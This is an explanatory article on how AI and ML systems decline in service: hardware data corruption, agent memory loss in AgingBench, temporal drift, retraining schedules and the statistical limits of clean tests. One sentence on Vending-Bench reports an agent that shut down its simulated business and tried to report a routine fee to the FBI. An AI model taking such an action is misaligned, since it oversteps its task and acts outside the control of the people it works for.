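Meta (2025) notes that a device may begin to fail computational checks only after months of use, and that such faults also depend on voltage, temperature and the data being processed. It therefore recommends testing devices frequently throughout their lives. ByteDance's *SDCs in the Wild* examines 23 faulty GPUs from a cluster that trains language models. It reports that these faults often appear later in a chip's life because of aging, and that standard test programs miss more than 60 per cent of faulty devices. A fault may affect only one unit of the chip and only certain data, so a general stress test can easily miss it.

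*The Anatomy of Silent Data Corruption* (2026) suggests that changing a single bit in a stored number, as testers often do, is too simple a way to imitate such faults. In its large simulation of faults in a GPU's circuits, most of the bit errors changed several bits at once, and some faults turned a result into zero, infinity or an invalid number.

A soak test of a new server would not reveal a fault that develops in its second year. An operator can look for such faults by running a fixed set of real requests on every chip at regular intervals and comparing the model's scores with stored values. The requests must be batched the same way each time, because a different batch size can change the last digits of the scores even on a healthy chip.

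### How AgingBench tests an agent's memory

An agent's memory can also decline while the serving software runs perfectly. Zhu and colleagues built AgingBench to measure this. Each test uses an invented history of 50 to 200 dated conversations, or sessions, between a user and an assistant. A generator inserts facts, such as the user's library card number, into ordinary conversation and later adds similar facts about other people. At set points in the history, the test freezes the memory and the agent answers questions. A program checks the answers against a key, so the scores don't depend on another model's judgement.

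The researchers carried out more than 400 runs with ten memory systems and six models. Their main tests had 50 sessions, about 122,000 tokens in all, with the basic facts in the first eight. They distinguish four mechanisms of decline, each of which could affect the retailer's agent:

- **Compression** loses details as the memory system writes and rewrites notes. "No refunds on sofas after assembly" might become "strict on sofa returns".
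- **Interference** occurs when a fact is still in memory but similar entries get in the way, as when the agent gives one customer another customer's delivery date.
- **Revision** errors occur when something changes and the agent uses the old version, such as the courier's former Saturday collections.
- **Maintenance** losses follow a change to the system itself, such as a new model taking over the notes.

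The table shows the range of losses across the ten memory systems with two of the newer models, OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna and Anthropic's Claude Haiku 5.5. Negative numbers mean that the agent kept more facts with the change of model than without it.

| Mechanism | Measure | GPT-6 Luna | Claude Haiku 5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compression | Early facts missing from memory at session 50 | 0 to 97% | 0 to 88% |
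| Interference | Fall in accuracy on facts still in memory | 3 to 37 points | 3 to 29 points |
| Revision | Changed values answered with another version | 4 to 85% | 4 to 81% |
| Maintenance | Extra facts lost after a change of model at session 30 | −1 to 24% | −5 to 3% |

### What went wrong with each kind of memory

Memory systems that kept every conversation lost no facts to compression but had trouble finding the right fact later. Systems that repeatedly rewrote a summary of limited length lost facts but had less trouble finding the right one. One of these, Consolidating, lost 97 per cent of the early facts with GPT-6 Luna but gave an outdated value in only 4 per cent of cases.

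Zhu and colleagues found that no memory system was best on every measure, but a simple notebook that the model edited after each session came close. With Claude Haiku 5.5, the notebook lost 1 per cent of facts to compression and 3 points of accuracy to interference. It lost nothing after the change of model, and 4 per cent of its answers were outdated. With the older GPT-4o mini, the same notebook lost 76 per cent of facts.

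Interference was hard to notice from the replies. In the simplest search-based system, which stores each exchange word for word and looks up the most similar ones, GPT-6 Luna's accuracy on early facts fell from 99 to 62 per cent between sessions 8 and 50. With GPT-4o mini in the same system, the agent rarely said it didn't know and increasingly gave a value belonging to someone else. The researchers had asked for only a name or number, which discourages a model from declining to answer.

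When GPT-6 Luna received the entire history instead, it still answered 94 per cent of questions correctly at session 50. A memory system may therefore do more harm than good for a strong model when the history is short enough to read at once. The older GPT-4o mini's accuracy fell from 93 to 8 per cent with the full history, which was close to its input limit.

Models made more errors on facts that had changed more often. In tests with 200 sessions, GPT-6 Luna with the search-based system gave the current value 97 per cent of the time after 6 versions and 32 per cent after 30. Each search returned about ten passages, so the latest version could easily be missing from the results. With the full history, the model still gave the current value in 83 per cent of cases after 30 versions, but it correctly counted the versions in only 6 per cent. An agent that needs such a total should probably keep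 a running count instead of working it out from old conversations.

Replacing the model that writes the notes barely affected memories that mostly keep what they store, but it could damage memories that rewrite themselves. When Claude Haiku 5.5 took over a Consolidating memory that the older Haiku 4.5 had built, the memory lost an extra 64 per cent of its early facts. An upgrade can therefore start a decline that becomes visible only several sessions later. Replacement could also help. After GPT-6 Luna took over GPT-4o mini's notebook, the notebook kept 21 per cent more of the facts than it would have otherwise. Most of these figures are averages over only 18 histories, and the results vary widely between histories. The 24 per cent loss in the table is only about two standard errors from zero.

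All these scores are probably too high for real work, because a direct question tells the agent what to look for. When tasks depended on a stored fact without stating it, such as an email to "my current nutritionist", accuracy fell across the systems tested, and most of the failed replies still looked complete. On the other hand, values change unusually often in the test histories. In the main tests, a value that changes has 24 versions in 50 sessions, far more than most customers' addresses would have.

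### Finding the stage that failed

A wrong answer can arise when the agent writes its notes, when it searches them, or when it uses what it has found. AgingBench separates these stages by replacing them one at a time with a perfect substitute, called an oracle. Let $A_1$ be the accuracy of the agent as it normally works. For $A_2$, the test hands the agent the relevant entries from its own memory, whatever it searches for. For $A_3$, it hands over the relevant passages from the original conversations. The total error then divides into three parts:

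$$1 - A_1 = \underbrace{(A_2 - A_1)}_{\text{search}} + \underbrace{(A_3 - A_2)}_{\text{writing}} + \underbrace{(1 - A_3)}_{\text{use}}$$

If an agent scores 60 per cent normally, 85 per cent with perfect search and 95 per cent with the original passages, search accounts for 25 percentage points of the error, writing for 10 and use for the remaining 5. The substituted material also includes similar facts about other people without marking which fact is right, so the agent still has to choose.

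In one test, the user's budgeting app worked with a bank called ZephyrBank, and an acquaintance's app worked with StarlingBank. When asked at session 50 which bank the user's app worked with, six of seven memory systems answered StarlingBank. Three of the six still held enough information to answer correctly and needed only better search. One of these had found the sentence "It integrates with a banking service known as StarlingBank" but not the earlier sentence that showed whose app "it" was. The other three had failed to record the link between the user's app and ZephyrBank, so no search could have recovered it.

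The division is only approximate, because the stages affect each other. For example, clutter from the search stage made the last stage harder. At session 50, GPT-6 Luna made errors on 2 or 3 per cent of questions when it was given only the relevant passages. When the researchers mixed those passages into what the agent had retrieved, errors rose to 20 per cent for one memory system, Mem0.

### One fact from storage to loss

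In another history, Zhu and colleagues traced one fact through two memories: a summary that GPT-6 Luna rewrote after every session, and a notebook that GPT-4o mini edited. The user says in session 4 that they are loyal to the skincare brand VelvetEssence, and never mentions it again. Other people's favourite cosmetics come up in later sessions.

| Session | Answer from the summary | Answer from the notebook |
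|---|---|---|
| 8 | VelvetEssence | VelvetEssence |
| 12 to 20 | VelvetEssence | MoonAura (a neighbour's brand) |
| 25 and 30 | VelvetEssence | Doesn't know |
| 35 | Not specified | SparkSilhouette (a colleague's) |
| 40 | Not specified | LushLuxe (a room-mate's) |
| 45 | PrismAura | LushLuxe |
| 50 | Doesn't know | LushLuxe |

The summary lost the line about VelvetEssence because of the line's position. At session 8 the line began at word 136 of 340. By session 30 it began at word 1,164 of 1,255, because each rewrite put new material ahead of it. The system gave the model a word limit, asked for one more attempt if the summary was too long, and then cut off the end if it was still too long. Every rewrite from session 31 to session 35 ran over the limit, and the line disappeared in one of them. As with the retailer's sofa note, the loss occurred only after the memory reached a certain size,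 so a test of 30 sessions would have missed it.

The notebook went wrong much earlier. GPT-4o mini recorded VelvetEssence as a store instead of a brand. This did no harm until session 12, when the notebook also contained a note about the neighbour's cosmetics. From then on the agent gave the neighbour's brand, although the right name was still in its notes. After session 24, a single update deleted 86 notes and left five, none of which contained the right name. Counting the notes would have revealed that update immediately, but no gradual trend would have predicted it.

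### One task that runs for a very long time

AgingBench runs each agent through a series of separate conversations. *Vending-Bench* (Backlund and Petersson, Andon Labs, 2025) instead gives each agent one continuous task, running a simulated vending machine business. The agent orders stock, sets prices and pays a small daily fee. A run could use more than 20 million tokens, far more than the models could read at once. The best models of early 2025 made money in most runs, but every model had runs that went wrong. Agents misread delivery schedules, forgot orders or drifted into long, irrelevant exchanges, and they rarely recovered. One agent decided to close the business, then tried to report the continuing daily fee to the FBI as a crime.

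Backlund and Petersson found no clear link between these failures and when the model's context window (the text it can read at once) filled up, so a simple lack of memory is an unlikely cause. Misunderstandings seem to have mattered more, because an agent that wrongly treats an order as delivered bases further decisions on that mistake.

Even without any aging, longer runs can also fail more often because they have more steps, just as the retailer's rare refund fault was more likely to appear over more conversations. An agent with a constant 0.1 per cent chance of going badly wrong at each step fails in about 18 per cent of 200-step runs and 86 per cent of 2,000-step runs.

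To show that the length of a run itself causes failures, a tester has to show that the risk of failure per step rises. One way is to take the runs still on course after 1,000 steps and compare their failure rate over the next 100 steps with the rate over the first 100. A more direct way is to save the simulated business at step 1,000 and give it to two agents, one with the full history and one with only a short, accurate description of the situation. If only the agent with the full history fails, something in that history is responsible. If both fail equally often, the situation itself is difficult.

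### Shortening a long run

Testers usually cannot wait a year, so they try to fit a year's wear into days. For serving software, the obvious method is to send requests faster. This works for leaks that depend on the number of requests but can fail for those that depend on elapsed time, as is suggested by the PyTorch server, which leaked faster under light load.

A tester can shorten an agent test by packing the difficult material into fewer sessions. AgingBench's 50-session histories contain as many competing facts as its 200-session ones but are only about a quarter as long. For most combinations of model and memory system, processing 18 of these shorter histories cost between $1 and $18 in model fees. The shorter histories leave out most of the routine conversation, and so most of the rewrites that a self-rewriting memory would go through. If each rewrite has a 1 per cent chance of losing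 a particular fact, the fact has a 61 per cent chance of surviving 50 rewrites but only a 13 per cent chance of surviving 200. The shorter test may therefore be too easy for this kind of memory, but it may be too hard for a search-based one, because similar facts arrive faster than in real use.

The quickest method is to start with a full memory. A tester writes a year's worth of notes into the retailer's memory file and starts asking questions the same day. This tests how well the agent searches and uses a large memory, but not how it writes notes itself. In the VelvetEssence case, a tester would probably have written a correct note about a favourite cosmetics brand, so the agent's mistake of recording a store would never have appeared.

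Copies of a real agent's memory avoid this problem. The retailer could save its agent's memory file every month, ask the agent the same questions with each copy loaded, and check the answers against the original conversations. It could also run a new model on last month's copy for several simulated sessions before letting it maintain the live file. None of these shortcuts makes a certificate expire sooner or increases a driver's uptime, so at least one complete copy of the system still has to run at normal speed.

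## Testing a model on data from later dates

A soak test that only sends requests written before it began will miss any decline caused by changes in the outside world, even if it runs for a year. To measure that decline without waiting for it, testers train a model on records up to some past date and test it on later ones.

Most of the evidence comes from predictive models, which estimate one number or category from a fixed list of inputs. Language models also become outdated, but mainly in the facts they have learned.

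### Three kinds of shift

Consider a model that estimates, when a patient arrives at an emergency department, the probability that doctors will admit them to a ward. The inputs $x$ are the patient's age, complaint and urgency, and the outcome $y$ is admission or discharge. The joint distribution of the two at time $t$ splits up in two ways:

$$P_t(x, y) = P_t(x)\,P_t(y \mid x) = P_t(y)\,P_t(x \mid y)$$

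Holzinger and Colletti (2026), in *Drift Happens*, name each kind of shift after the part that changes between training (time 0) and use (time $t$):

| Kind | Condition | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Covariate shift | $P_t(x) \neq P_0(x)$, but $P_t(y \mid x) = P_0(y \mid x)$ | A retirement village opens nearby and more of the patients are old |
| Label shift | $P_t(y) \neq P_0(y)$ | A bad winter raises the share of patients who need a ward |
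| Concept shift | $P_t(y \mid x) \neq P_0(y \mid x)$ | A new short-stay ward takes patients whom doctors used to send home |

Covariate shift does no harm to a model that has learned $P(y \mid x)$ exactly, but real models are weakest where they had little training data. For example, a model trained on data from a hospital that saw few patients over 85 may make poor predictions when many arrive.

For label shift, *Keeping Medical AI Healthy and Trustworthy* (2025) adds the condition that $P(x \mid y)$ stays the same. Patients who need a ward look as they always did, but there are more of them. Suppose half of admitted patients and a tenth of the others are short of breath. If doctors admit 20 per cent of all patients, the probability of admission for a breathless patient is

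$$\frac{0.2 \times 0.5}{0.2 \times 0.5 + 0.8 \times 0.1} \approx 56\%$$

If they admit 40 per cent, it rises to 77 per cent. Label shift therefore changes $P(y \mid x)$ too, but an engineer who knows the new admission rate can correct for it without retraining. To correct for concept shift, the hospital has to collect new outcomes and learn the new relation from them.

### Which shifts look like a dormant fault

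A sudden change in the world can make a model fail suddenly, even if the model had no dormant behaviour. Vietnam's 2025 administrative reform, the subject of *ViAdminShift* (2026), was a single event that made many stored facts wrong. Tests on old records can show how a model would have performed after similar changes in the past, but not how it will perform after the next one.

Seasonal shift resembles a dormant fault much more closely. A model trained on records from January to November has a gap from the day of its release, but the gap has no effect until December.

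Gradual change can also have a sudden effect if people act on the model's output only when it is above a certain level. Suppose a hospital opens an extra ward when the model forecasts more than 45 admissions, and each year the model underestimates admissions by one more. On a day with 50 admissions, the forecast is 49 after one year and 46 after four, so the ward opens. After five years the forecast is 45 and the ward stays shut. Staff would see five years of correct decisions and then a wrong one, although the error had grown at the same rate throughout.

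### Running the test

The tester sorts the records by date, picks a start date, trains the model only on earlier records and tests it separately on each later month or quarter. The tester then moves the start date and repeats everything. Holzinger and Colletti arrange the results in a matrix,

$$M_{ij} = \operatorname{perf}(f_i, D_j)$$

where $f_i$ is the model trained on everything up to period $i$ and $D_j$ is the data from period $j$. The diagonal holds the scores of fresh models. Averaging the cells that have the same gap $j - i$ gives performance at each model age, and plotting those averages shows the decline.

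Tests should use several start dates, because with only one, the model's age and the calendar date advance together, and a hard winter looks like aging. *Interpretable Cyber-Physical Attack Detection in Smart Grids* (2026) reports a score of 0.80 out of 1 from one split by date. Eight start dates gave an average of 0.88, with a standard deviation of 0.06, so the single split's score was near the low end of the range. Start dates should also cover all seasons, and the tester should check how many of them contribute to each point on the plot, since only the earliest can supply results for the oldest models.

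Training must use only information that was available on the start date, including when choosing settings. It must exclude corrections that staff made to the records later and outcomes that were not yet known. In one of the four hospital systems that Kopanitsa (2026) studied in *Validation is not enough*, a confirmed diagnosis took two to eight weeks to arrive. A model trained there on 1 March could not have learned from most of February's patients, so a test that includes their diagnoses in the training data is too easy.

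### How a random split hides the decline

Many developers still shuffle all their records and hold some back at random for testing. Suppose a hospital sees 1,000 patients a year and keeps introducing new complaint codes, so that the number of patients with a code that did not exist at the start grows by 100 each year. The model is right for 90 per cent of patients whose codes appeared in its training data and 50 per cent of the rest.

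| Age of model | Patients with unfamiliar codes | Correct predictions |
|---|---|---|
| New | 0 | 90% |
| 1 year | 100 | 86% |
| 2 years | 200 | 82% |
| 3 years | 300 | 78% |

If the tester shuffles the records of all these years together, the training part contains every code and the test gives 90 per cent. No model in service could match that, because it cannot be trained on the records of future patients.

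The gap can be large in real data. *SEROA* (2026) reports that three models for classifying encrypted network traffic scored above 90 per cent on a random split and roughly 75 per cent on a split by date. For flight delays, *Aeolus* (2025) reports that a random split raised AUC by 0.057 on average compared with a split by date. AUC is the probability that a model ranks a random positive case above a random negative one, and 0.5 is equivalent to guessing. Shuffling inflates the scores of some models more than others. In the smart-grid tests, the model that also read the four preceding time windows had the highest shuffled score, 0.99, and the largest drop, to 0.87, probably because shuffling puts near-copies of the test windows in the training data.

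However, the size of the gap depends on the start date. *How Much Fresh Data Should CTR Recalibration Use?* (2026), a study of models that predict clicks on advertisements, found that a random split gave an AUC about 0.014 higher than a split by date with one start date, and almost the same AUC with another. A small gap from one start date is therefore weak evidence that a model will keep performing well. Some fields have barely started testing models on later data. None of the ten studies reviewed in *Machine Learning on the Pediatric Intensive Care (PIC) Database* (2026) had trained on earlier years and tested on later ones.

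### Vela's 32 datasets

In *Temporal quality degradation in AI models* (2022), Vela, Sharp and colleagues carried out what they called the first analysis of AI "aging". It was probably the first systematic one to cover several industries. They used 32 datasets: two on weather in Basel, four on delays in hospital examinations, 15 on flight delays at US airports and 11 on share prices. They tested four standard types of model on each dataset: ridge regression (a form of linear regression), a random forest, gradient boosting and a neural network. They chose data without abrupt changes in the quantity to be predicted, and kept only models that predicted well when new.

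Each trial trained a model on one year of data ending at a random date $t_0$ and tested it after a random delay $dT$. They ran 20,000 such trials and measured the error relative to that of the new model:

$$E_{rel}(dT) = \frac{MSE(t_0 + dT)}{MSE(t_0)}$$

where MSE is the average squared error. A value of 2 means that the squared error has doubled.

Performance declined in 91 per cent of the 128 pairs of model and dataset. Error grew slowly in some pairs, while in others it stayed low for a long time and then rose steeply. One neural network was accurate for about a year before it failed. In still other pairs the typical error hardly changed but the worst errors grew, which an average would have hidden. Errors at some airports and hospitals rose and fell in a 365-day cycle, although the data showed no obvious seasonal pattern. A neural network trained on three months of weather data had a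 stronger yearly cycle in its errors, with higher peaks, than the same network trained on a full year.

The 91 per cent figure is less reliable than it looks. Vela and colleagues did not state how large a rise in error counted as a decline, and the 128 pairs are far from independent, since 26 of the 32 datasets cover US airports and US shares that presumably reacted to the same events. Squared error also grows with the size of the quantity predicted. If a share price doubles and the model's percentage error stays the same, $E_{rel}$ is 4 unless the prices were rescaled.

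### Is aging more than a change in the data?

Vela and colleagues concluded that aging is a "completely different phenomenon" from drift in the data, and that its causes lie in the models. Their best evidence is that ridge regression stayed accurate on the dataset where the neural network failed. They also argued that random start dates minimise the effect of any overall drift.

Taken literally, the claim cannot be right for a frozen model. Its expected error at time $t$ is

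$$L_t = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y) \sim P_t}\big[\ell(f(x), y)\big]$$

where $\ell$ measures how wrong one prediction is. The model $f$ has no subscript $t$, so only a change in $P_t$ can change the expected error. Random start dates average over such changes without removing them, and a smooth graph of the outcome does not rule out a change in how the inputs relate to it. Even data with no long-term trend can produce a decline, because next week usually resembles the last week of training more than next year does.

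The amount of visible drift in the data is a poor guide to how much worse a model will perform, because models respond to drift differently. A random forest averages outcomes from its training data, so it can never predict a share price above the highest in that data. It would look stable until the price passed that level, whereas a linear model can follow the trend upwards.

Holzinger and Colletti offer another reason for such differences. They trained models to tell male from female pupils in US school portraits taken between 1905 and 2013. Convolutional networks, which pick out small local details, started at about 93 per cent accuracy and lost almost 14 points on later years. A small network without that ability started at 69 per cent and lost 7 points. They suggest that the details that best separate the sexes in one period, such as hairstyles, are also the first to change. But a model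 that starts with higher accuracy can lose more before it is only guessing. The convolutional networks were also still well ahead after their loss, at 79 per cent against 62, so a slower decline alone is a bad reason to choose a model.

The later data may also simply be harder. Iovine, Ziffer and Della Valle (2026), in *Tracking Adaptation Time*, compare the old model with one trained on the target period itself:

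$$g(t, \tau) = \frac{A(t, \tau)}{A(\tau, \tau)}$$

Here $A(t, \tau)$ is the accuracy at time $\tau$ of a model trained at time $t$. On the same collection of portraits, the accuracy of a model from around 1970 fell from 99 per cent to 77 per cent on later years, which was still about 90 per cent of the accuracy of fresh models. Fresh models must therefore have averaged about 86 per cent, so 13 of the 22 percentage points lost came from harder portraits and only 9 from the model's age. Vela and colleagues made no such comparison. *TabReD* (2024) notes that later data are sometimes less noisy, so an aging model can seem to improve when a fresh one would have improved more.

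A tester who wants to know which kind of shift is responsible can divide the loss. The method used in *Realistic Evaluation of TabPFN v2 in Open Environments* (2025) relies on inputs $S$ that are common to the old period $P$ and the new period $Q$. If $R_P(x)$ and $R_Q(x)$ are the model's expected errors on input $x$ in each period, then

$$\mathbb{E}_Q[R_Q] - \mathbb{E}_P[R_P] = \underbrace{\mathbb{E}_S[R_P] - \mathbb{E}_P[R_P]}_{\text{inputs}} + \underbrace{\mathbb{E}_S[R_Q] - \mathbb{E}_S[R_P]}_{\text{relation}} + \underbrace{\mathbb{E}_Q[R_Q] - \mathbb{E}_S[R_Q]}_{\text{inputs}}$$

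The middle term compares the same inputs in both periods, so it isolates the change in the relation between inputs and outcomes. Applying this comparison to Vela's data would show how much of the "aging" was concept shift that a graph of the outcome could not reveal.

### Evidence from hospitals

Medicine has the best records of models getting worse over time. In *AI Gone Astray*, Yang, Karstens and colleagues (2022) rebuilt commercial methods for predicting sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection. Over a decade, the AUC of one model fell from 0.729 to 0.525, close to the 0.5 expected from guessing.

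AUC measures only ranking, though, and can miss a serious decline. Williams, Sinha and colleagues (2026), in *Simulation of covariate and concept drift in machine learning hospital admission prediction*, trained an admission model on 133,814 visits to an Australian emergency department in 2016 and 2017, then tested it on every quarter from 2018 to 2023. The average AUC was 0.875, slightly better than the 0.860 on the training data. But the hospital would forecast beds by adding up the patients' probabilities, and that forecast was wrong by an average of 7.4 beds a day. The department saw about 208 patients a day, so the forecast would be that far off if every patient's probability were 3.6 percentage points too low, an error that would not change the ranking. The paper compares the 7.4 beds with an error of 0.04 on the training data, which is too low to be a fair baseline. But the error also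 varied between the later quarters, from 0.5 to 13.1 beds, and was worst during Western Australia's first large wave of COVID-19.

Probabilities are calibrated when they match the observed frequencies. Kopanitsa found that calibration also failed before ranking did in deployed hospital systems that nobody had retrained or adjusted for 18 to 24 months. For a system that warns of deteriorating patients, AUC, which measures ranking, fell from 0.82 before release to 0.81 in the first six months and 0.78 afterwards. The calibration slope, which is 1 for a well-calibrated model and lower if the predictions are too extreme, fell from 1.01 to 0.88 and then 0.71 over the same periods.

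The decline was gradual and was associated more with missing and late inputs than with changes in the patients. Laboratory results, for example, were more often unavailable when the model ran. Some apparent drift may therefore be a fault in the data supply, which engineers can repair without changing the model. These are associations from one organisation, with the systems anonymised, so outsiders cannot check them. Alerts can also make a warning system look less accurate than it is, because a patient whom doctors treat early after an alert may never deteriorate.

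An unrecorded input can likewise make a relation seem to reverse. *Predicting Call Abandonment in a Health Care Call Center* (2026) describes models trained on data from a call centre's early months that scored an AUC of 0.32 to 0.38 on later data, worse than guessing. Staff had become more skilled and managers had changed the staffing. When the researchers added operational measures to the inputs, one model trained on the same early months scored 0.715.

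A model can still perform well on data from many years later. In *Machine Learning-Driven Prediction of Intensive Care Units Mortality and Length of Stay* (2026), a Hong Kong study, a model trained on patients from 2008 predicted deaths in 2018 with an AUC of 0.85, compared with 0.88 for one trained on patients from 2017. AUC measures only how well a model ranks patients by risk, so the old model's probabilities may have been wrong.

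### Language models and the end of their training data

A language model stores facts as they stood at its cutoff, the date its training data ended. *LLMs Don't Know What They Know* (2026) gives GPT-5's reported cutoff as September 2024. Such dates are only a rough guide. *LLMLagBench* (2025) found that some models have several partial cutoffs, and that the dates developers declare can differ by months to years from those found in tests.

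A model's knowledge declines gradually around the training cutoff. In *Large Language Models Lack Temporal Awareness of Medical Knowledge* (2026), accuracy on current medical guidelines fell roughly in a straight line with the year of the guideline, without a sharp drop at the cutoff. One likely reason is that people write about a fact for years, so the training data contain much more text about the old version than the new. A model may still score the old fact higher even when it has learned the new one. *ViAdminShift* summarises an experiment in which four models gave a former office-holder a higher score than the current one in 4 to 10 per cent of cases. Adding a line with the date before the question corrected 61 to 81 per cent of these cases.

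A tester should count outdated answers separately from invented ones. *Detecting Outdated Knowledge in Large Language Models* (2026) does this by comparing each answer with a list of everyone who has held a given office. A former holder's name is outdated, while a name that was never on the list would have been wrong even when the model was released. The tester should also check that the answer key is current, because *When Benchmarks Age* (2025) points out that popular test sets contain answers that have since gone out of date, so a model can lose marks for a correct answer.

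Whether performance declines after the cutoff can depend on the form of the questions. *Test of Time* (2025) tested eight models with questions that a language model had written from research papers, and found no decline after the cutoff over 26 months. A decline did appear with fill-in-the-blank questions made from the same papers. These probably depend more on remembering the text, and the other questions more on reasoning. A decline can therefore mean that a model had seen the older answers in training, while steady performance can mean that the questions did not need recent knowledge. For the retailer's agent, a useful test would use questions about things that have changed, such as the courier's collection days.

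A language model usually has only one cutoff, so the tester cannot repeat the test from many start dates. Putting the same questions to models with different cutoffs partly makes up for this. There are also small families of models trained only on text from before fixed dates, three of which appear in *LLMs Don't Know What They Know*. Newer models are not necessarily safer in this respect, since *Asking For An Old Friend* (2026) summarises earlier experiments in which they were more capable but often declined faster on tasks about the future.

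### When retraining helps

Retraining works best against gradual change when outcomes arrive quickly. Williams, Sinha and colleagues (2026), in *Optimising Retraining Frequency for a Paediatric Emergency Department Admission Prediction Model*, simulated five years at a children's hospital in Perth under ten schedules, seven of which appear here:

| Retraining | Mean error, beds a day | Median error |
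|---|---|---|
| Weekly | 2.57 | 2.14 |
| Monthly | 2.73 | 2.15 |
| Every 3 months | 3.69 | 2.48 |
| Every 6 months | 3.53 | 2.55 |
| Yearly | 4.08 | 2.96 |
| Every 3 years | 5.86 | 4.50 |
| Never | 7.69 | 8.06 |

Without retraining, the error grew from 2.7 beds in 2019 to 10.6 in 2024, more than a quarter of the hospital's daily admissions. Monthly retraining was about as good as weekly retraining and needed a quarter of the computing. Even the model retrained weekly was wrong by 5 beds a day in the third quarter of 2021, when patient numbers varied most from day to day.

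The three-month schedule did worse on average than the six-month one, although its median was slightly better, so a few very bad weeks must have raised its average. Perhaps one retraining drew on an unusual period and the resulting model stayed in use until the next retraining. Developers must also choose how far back the training data should go. In the general hospital, each retraining used all past data, and the bed error still rose over the years, perhaps because too little of that data reflected recent changes. A model trained only on recent data can also deteriorate. *Adversarial Drift-Aware Predictive Transfer* (2026) reports that a clinical model trained on a single year lost 11.5 per cent of its performance within two years at a second health system, compared with 2.6 per cent for a method designed to withstand drift. Training on less than a year of data can also leave out December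 again.

Automatic retraining can also build faults into the new model. If laboratory results arrive late for a month, the model may learn to predict without them and then predict badly when they arrive on time again. If early treatment after an alert prevents deterioration, the model may learn that the patients who most needed the alert are at low risk. Vela and colleagues note that a retrained neural network can lose what it learned before, and that results can depend on the random numbers used in training. Both Australian studies are simulations, and *Beyond Model Development in Healthcare AI* (2026), a review of reviews, reports that most of the evidence for automated retraining comes from old or simulated data.

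If the ranking has held and only the probabilities are off, the engineer can take the smaller step of recalibration, which adjusts the model's output to match recent frequencies without changing the model. For a language model, the equivalent is usually to supply current documents with each request. Those documents can also go out of date, and *When Benchmarks Age* found that outdated passages pulled models towards obsolete answers. The retailer's courier timetable therefore needs an expiry date.

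A retrained model is a new release, so earlier test results no longer cover it. Before it replaces the old model, the tester should run both on the same recent records, which neither has trained on, and compare their average performance, their worst weeks and their calibration.

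## What clean tests say about rare states

Before a retrained model or any other new release goes live, its testers hope to see no failures at all. Even a perfectly clean result leaves room for some. Suppose each request fails with the same probability $p$, independently of the others. The probability that $n$ tests all pass is then $(1-p)^n$. For 95 per cent confidence, the tester looks for the failure rate at which a clean result would occur only 5 per cent of the time:

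$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p \approx \frac{-\ln 0.05}{n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

Statisticians call this the rule of three. After 3,000 clean tests, the failure rate could still be as high as 1 in 1,000, which would mean 1,000 failures a day in a system handling a million daily requests. After the retailer's trial of 500 conversations, the rate could be as high as 0.6 per cent, or about 263 bad conversations a year. These are upper limits, and the true rate may be zero.

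The limit is often too optimistic because the tests are not independent. A tester who rewords 300 questions ten times each has 3,000 tests but may learn little more than from the original 300. If an automatic checker detects only half of the failures, the limit doubles. If a team fixes each failure and reruns the same tests until they all pass, the rule doesn't apply to the final result, because the team has fitted the system to those tests.

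### Why testing alone cannot show very high reliability

In 1993 two NASA engineers, Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, worked out what such limits mean for aircraft. Suppose the software may fail with a probability of only $10^{-9}$ during a ten-hour flight. Its average time to failure must then be

$$\frac{10 \text{ hours}}{10^{-9}} = 10^{10} \text{ hours} \approx 1.14 \text{ million years}$$

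and a tester running 10,000 copies at once would expect to wait 114 years for the first failure.

A developer could try to avoid the wait by repairing bugs as they appear and extrapolating the improvement. In one experiment, the probability of failure per input fell from 98 per cent after one repair to 0.08 per cent after six. If that trend continued, the program would need 23 repairs to reach the required level, and finding the 23rd bug alone would take about 340,000 years.

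Alternatively, separate teams can write several versions of a program and combine the outputs by vote, which works well if the versions fail independently. But a joint failure that occurs once in ten million hours could be a thousand times more frequent than independence implies, and a hundred years of testing would still probably miss it. In an experiment by Knight and Leveson, 27 versions of one program processed a million inputs and failed together far more often than independent programs would.

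Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, reached a similar conclusion by a Bayesian method, which starts from a tester's existing belief and revises it as evidence arrives. If the tester has no opinion about the failure rate and the system has run for a time $t_0$ without failing, the probability that it runs for a further time $t$ is

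$$R(t) = \frac{t_0}{t_0 + t}$$

After a clean two-week soak test, the chance of two more clean weeks is therefore even, but the chance of a clean year is only about 4 per cent.

A tester who already has reasons to trust the system can include them. In the simplest version, where a number $b$ represents earlier confidence in hours, the formula becomes

$$R(t) = \frac{b + t_0}{b + t_0 + t}$$

and the median time to the next failure is $b + t_0$. To claim a median of a million hours after 1,000 hours of clean testing, the tester must have believed in 999,000 hours beforehand. Almost all of the confidence then comes from the earlier belief, which needs evidence of its own.

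Faults this rare exist. Littlewood and Strigini cite data on some large systems in which about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in 5,000 years of running.

### What other evidence can add

Ashmore (2014), in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability*, argues that engineers can put a figure on software reliability in at least one meaningful case, though probably not in every case. Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, point out that they never proposed a fixed numerical limit. Cheaper computers now allow far more simulated testing, but the main doubt then is whether the simulator and the checker are right.

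Knowledge of how a team works is one possible source of earlier confidence, but it adds less than people expect. If a development method has succeeded $n$ times out of $n$, and the assessor started with no opinion of it, the probability that it succeeds next time is

$$\frac{n+1}{n+2}$$

After ten successes, the next product has an 11/12 chance of succeeding, which leaves about an 8 per cent chance that it falls short. The calculation also assumes that the new product resembles the old ones, and Littlewood and Strigini know of no accepted way to measure that similarity for software.

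Evidence about the design can help more when it supports a claim about the "probability of perfection", the chance that a component has no relevant fault at all. Littlewood and Strigini argue that good practice and proof are evidence for this. The claim is especially useful for systems that run for years, because even a low failure rate per request makes a failure nearly certain over enough requests. But if a component has a 99 per cent chance of containing no relevant fault, the chance that such a fault ever causes a failure is at most 1 per cent, however long the component runs and whatever the date. Clean tests on ordinary days cannot support a claim about future dates.

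### Where the rule of three breaks down

The rule assumes that testers draw their tests from the conditions of use. Suppose a share $w$ of real use takes place in a state that no test reached. If the failure rate is $p_1$ in the tested conditions and $p_2$ in the untested state, the overall rate is

$$p = (1-w)\,p_1 + w\,p_2$$

Clean tests put an upper bound of $3/n$ on $p_1$, but $p_2$ could still be anything up to 1. More tests of the same kind reduce only the first term, so the upper bound on $p$ cannot fall below $w$.

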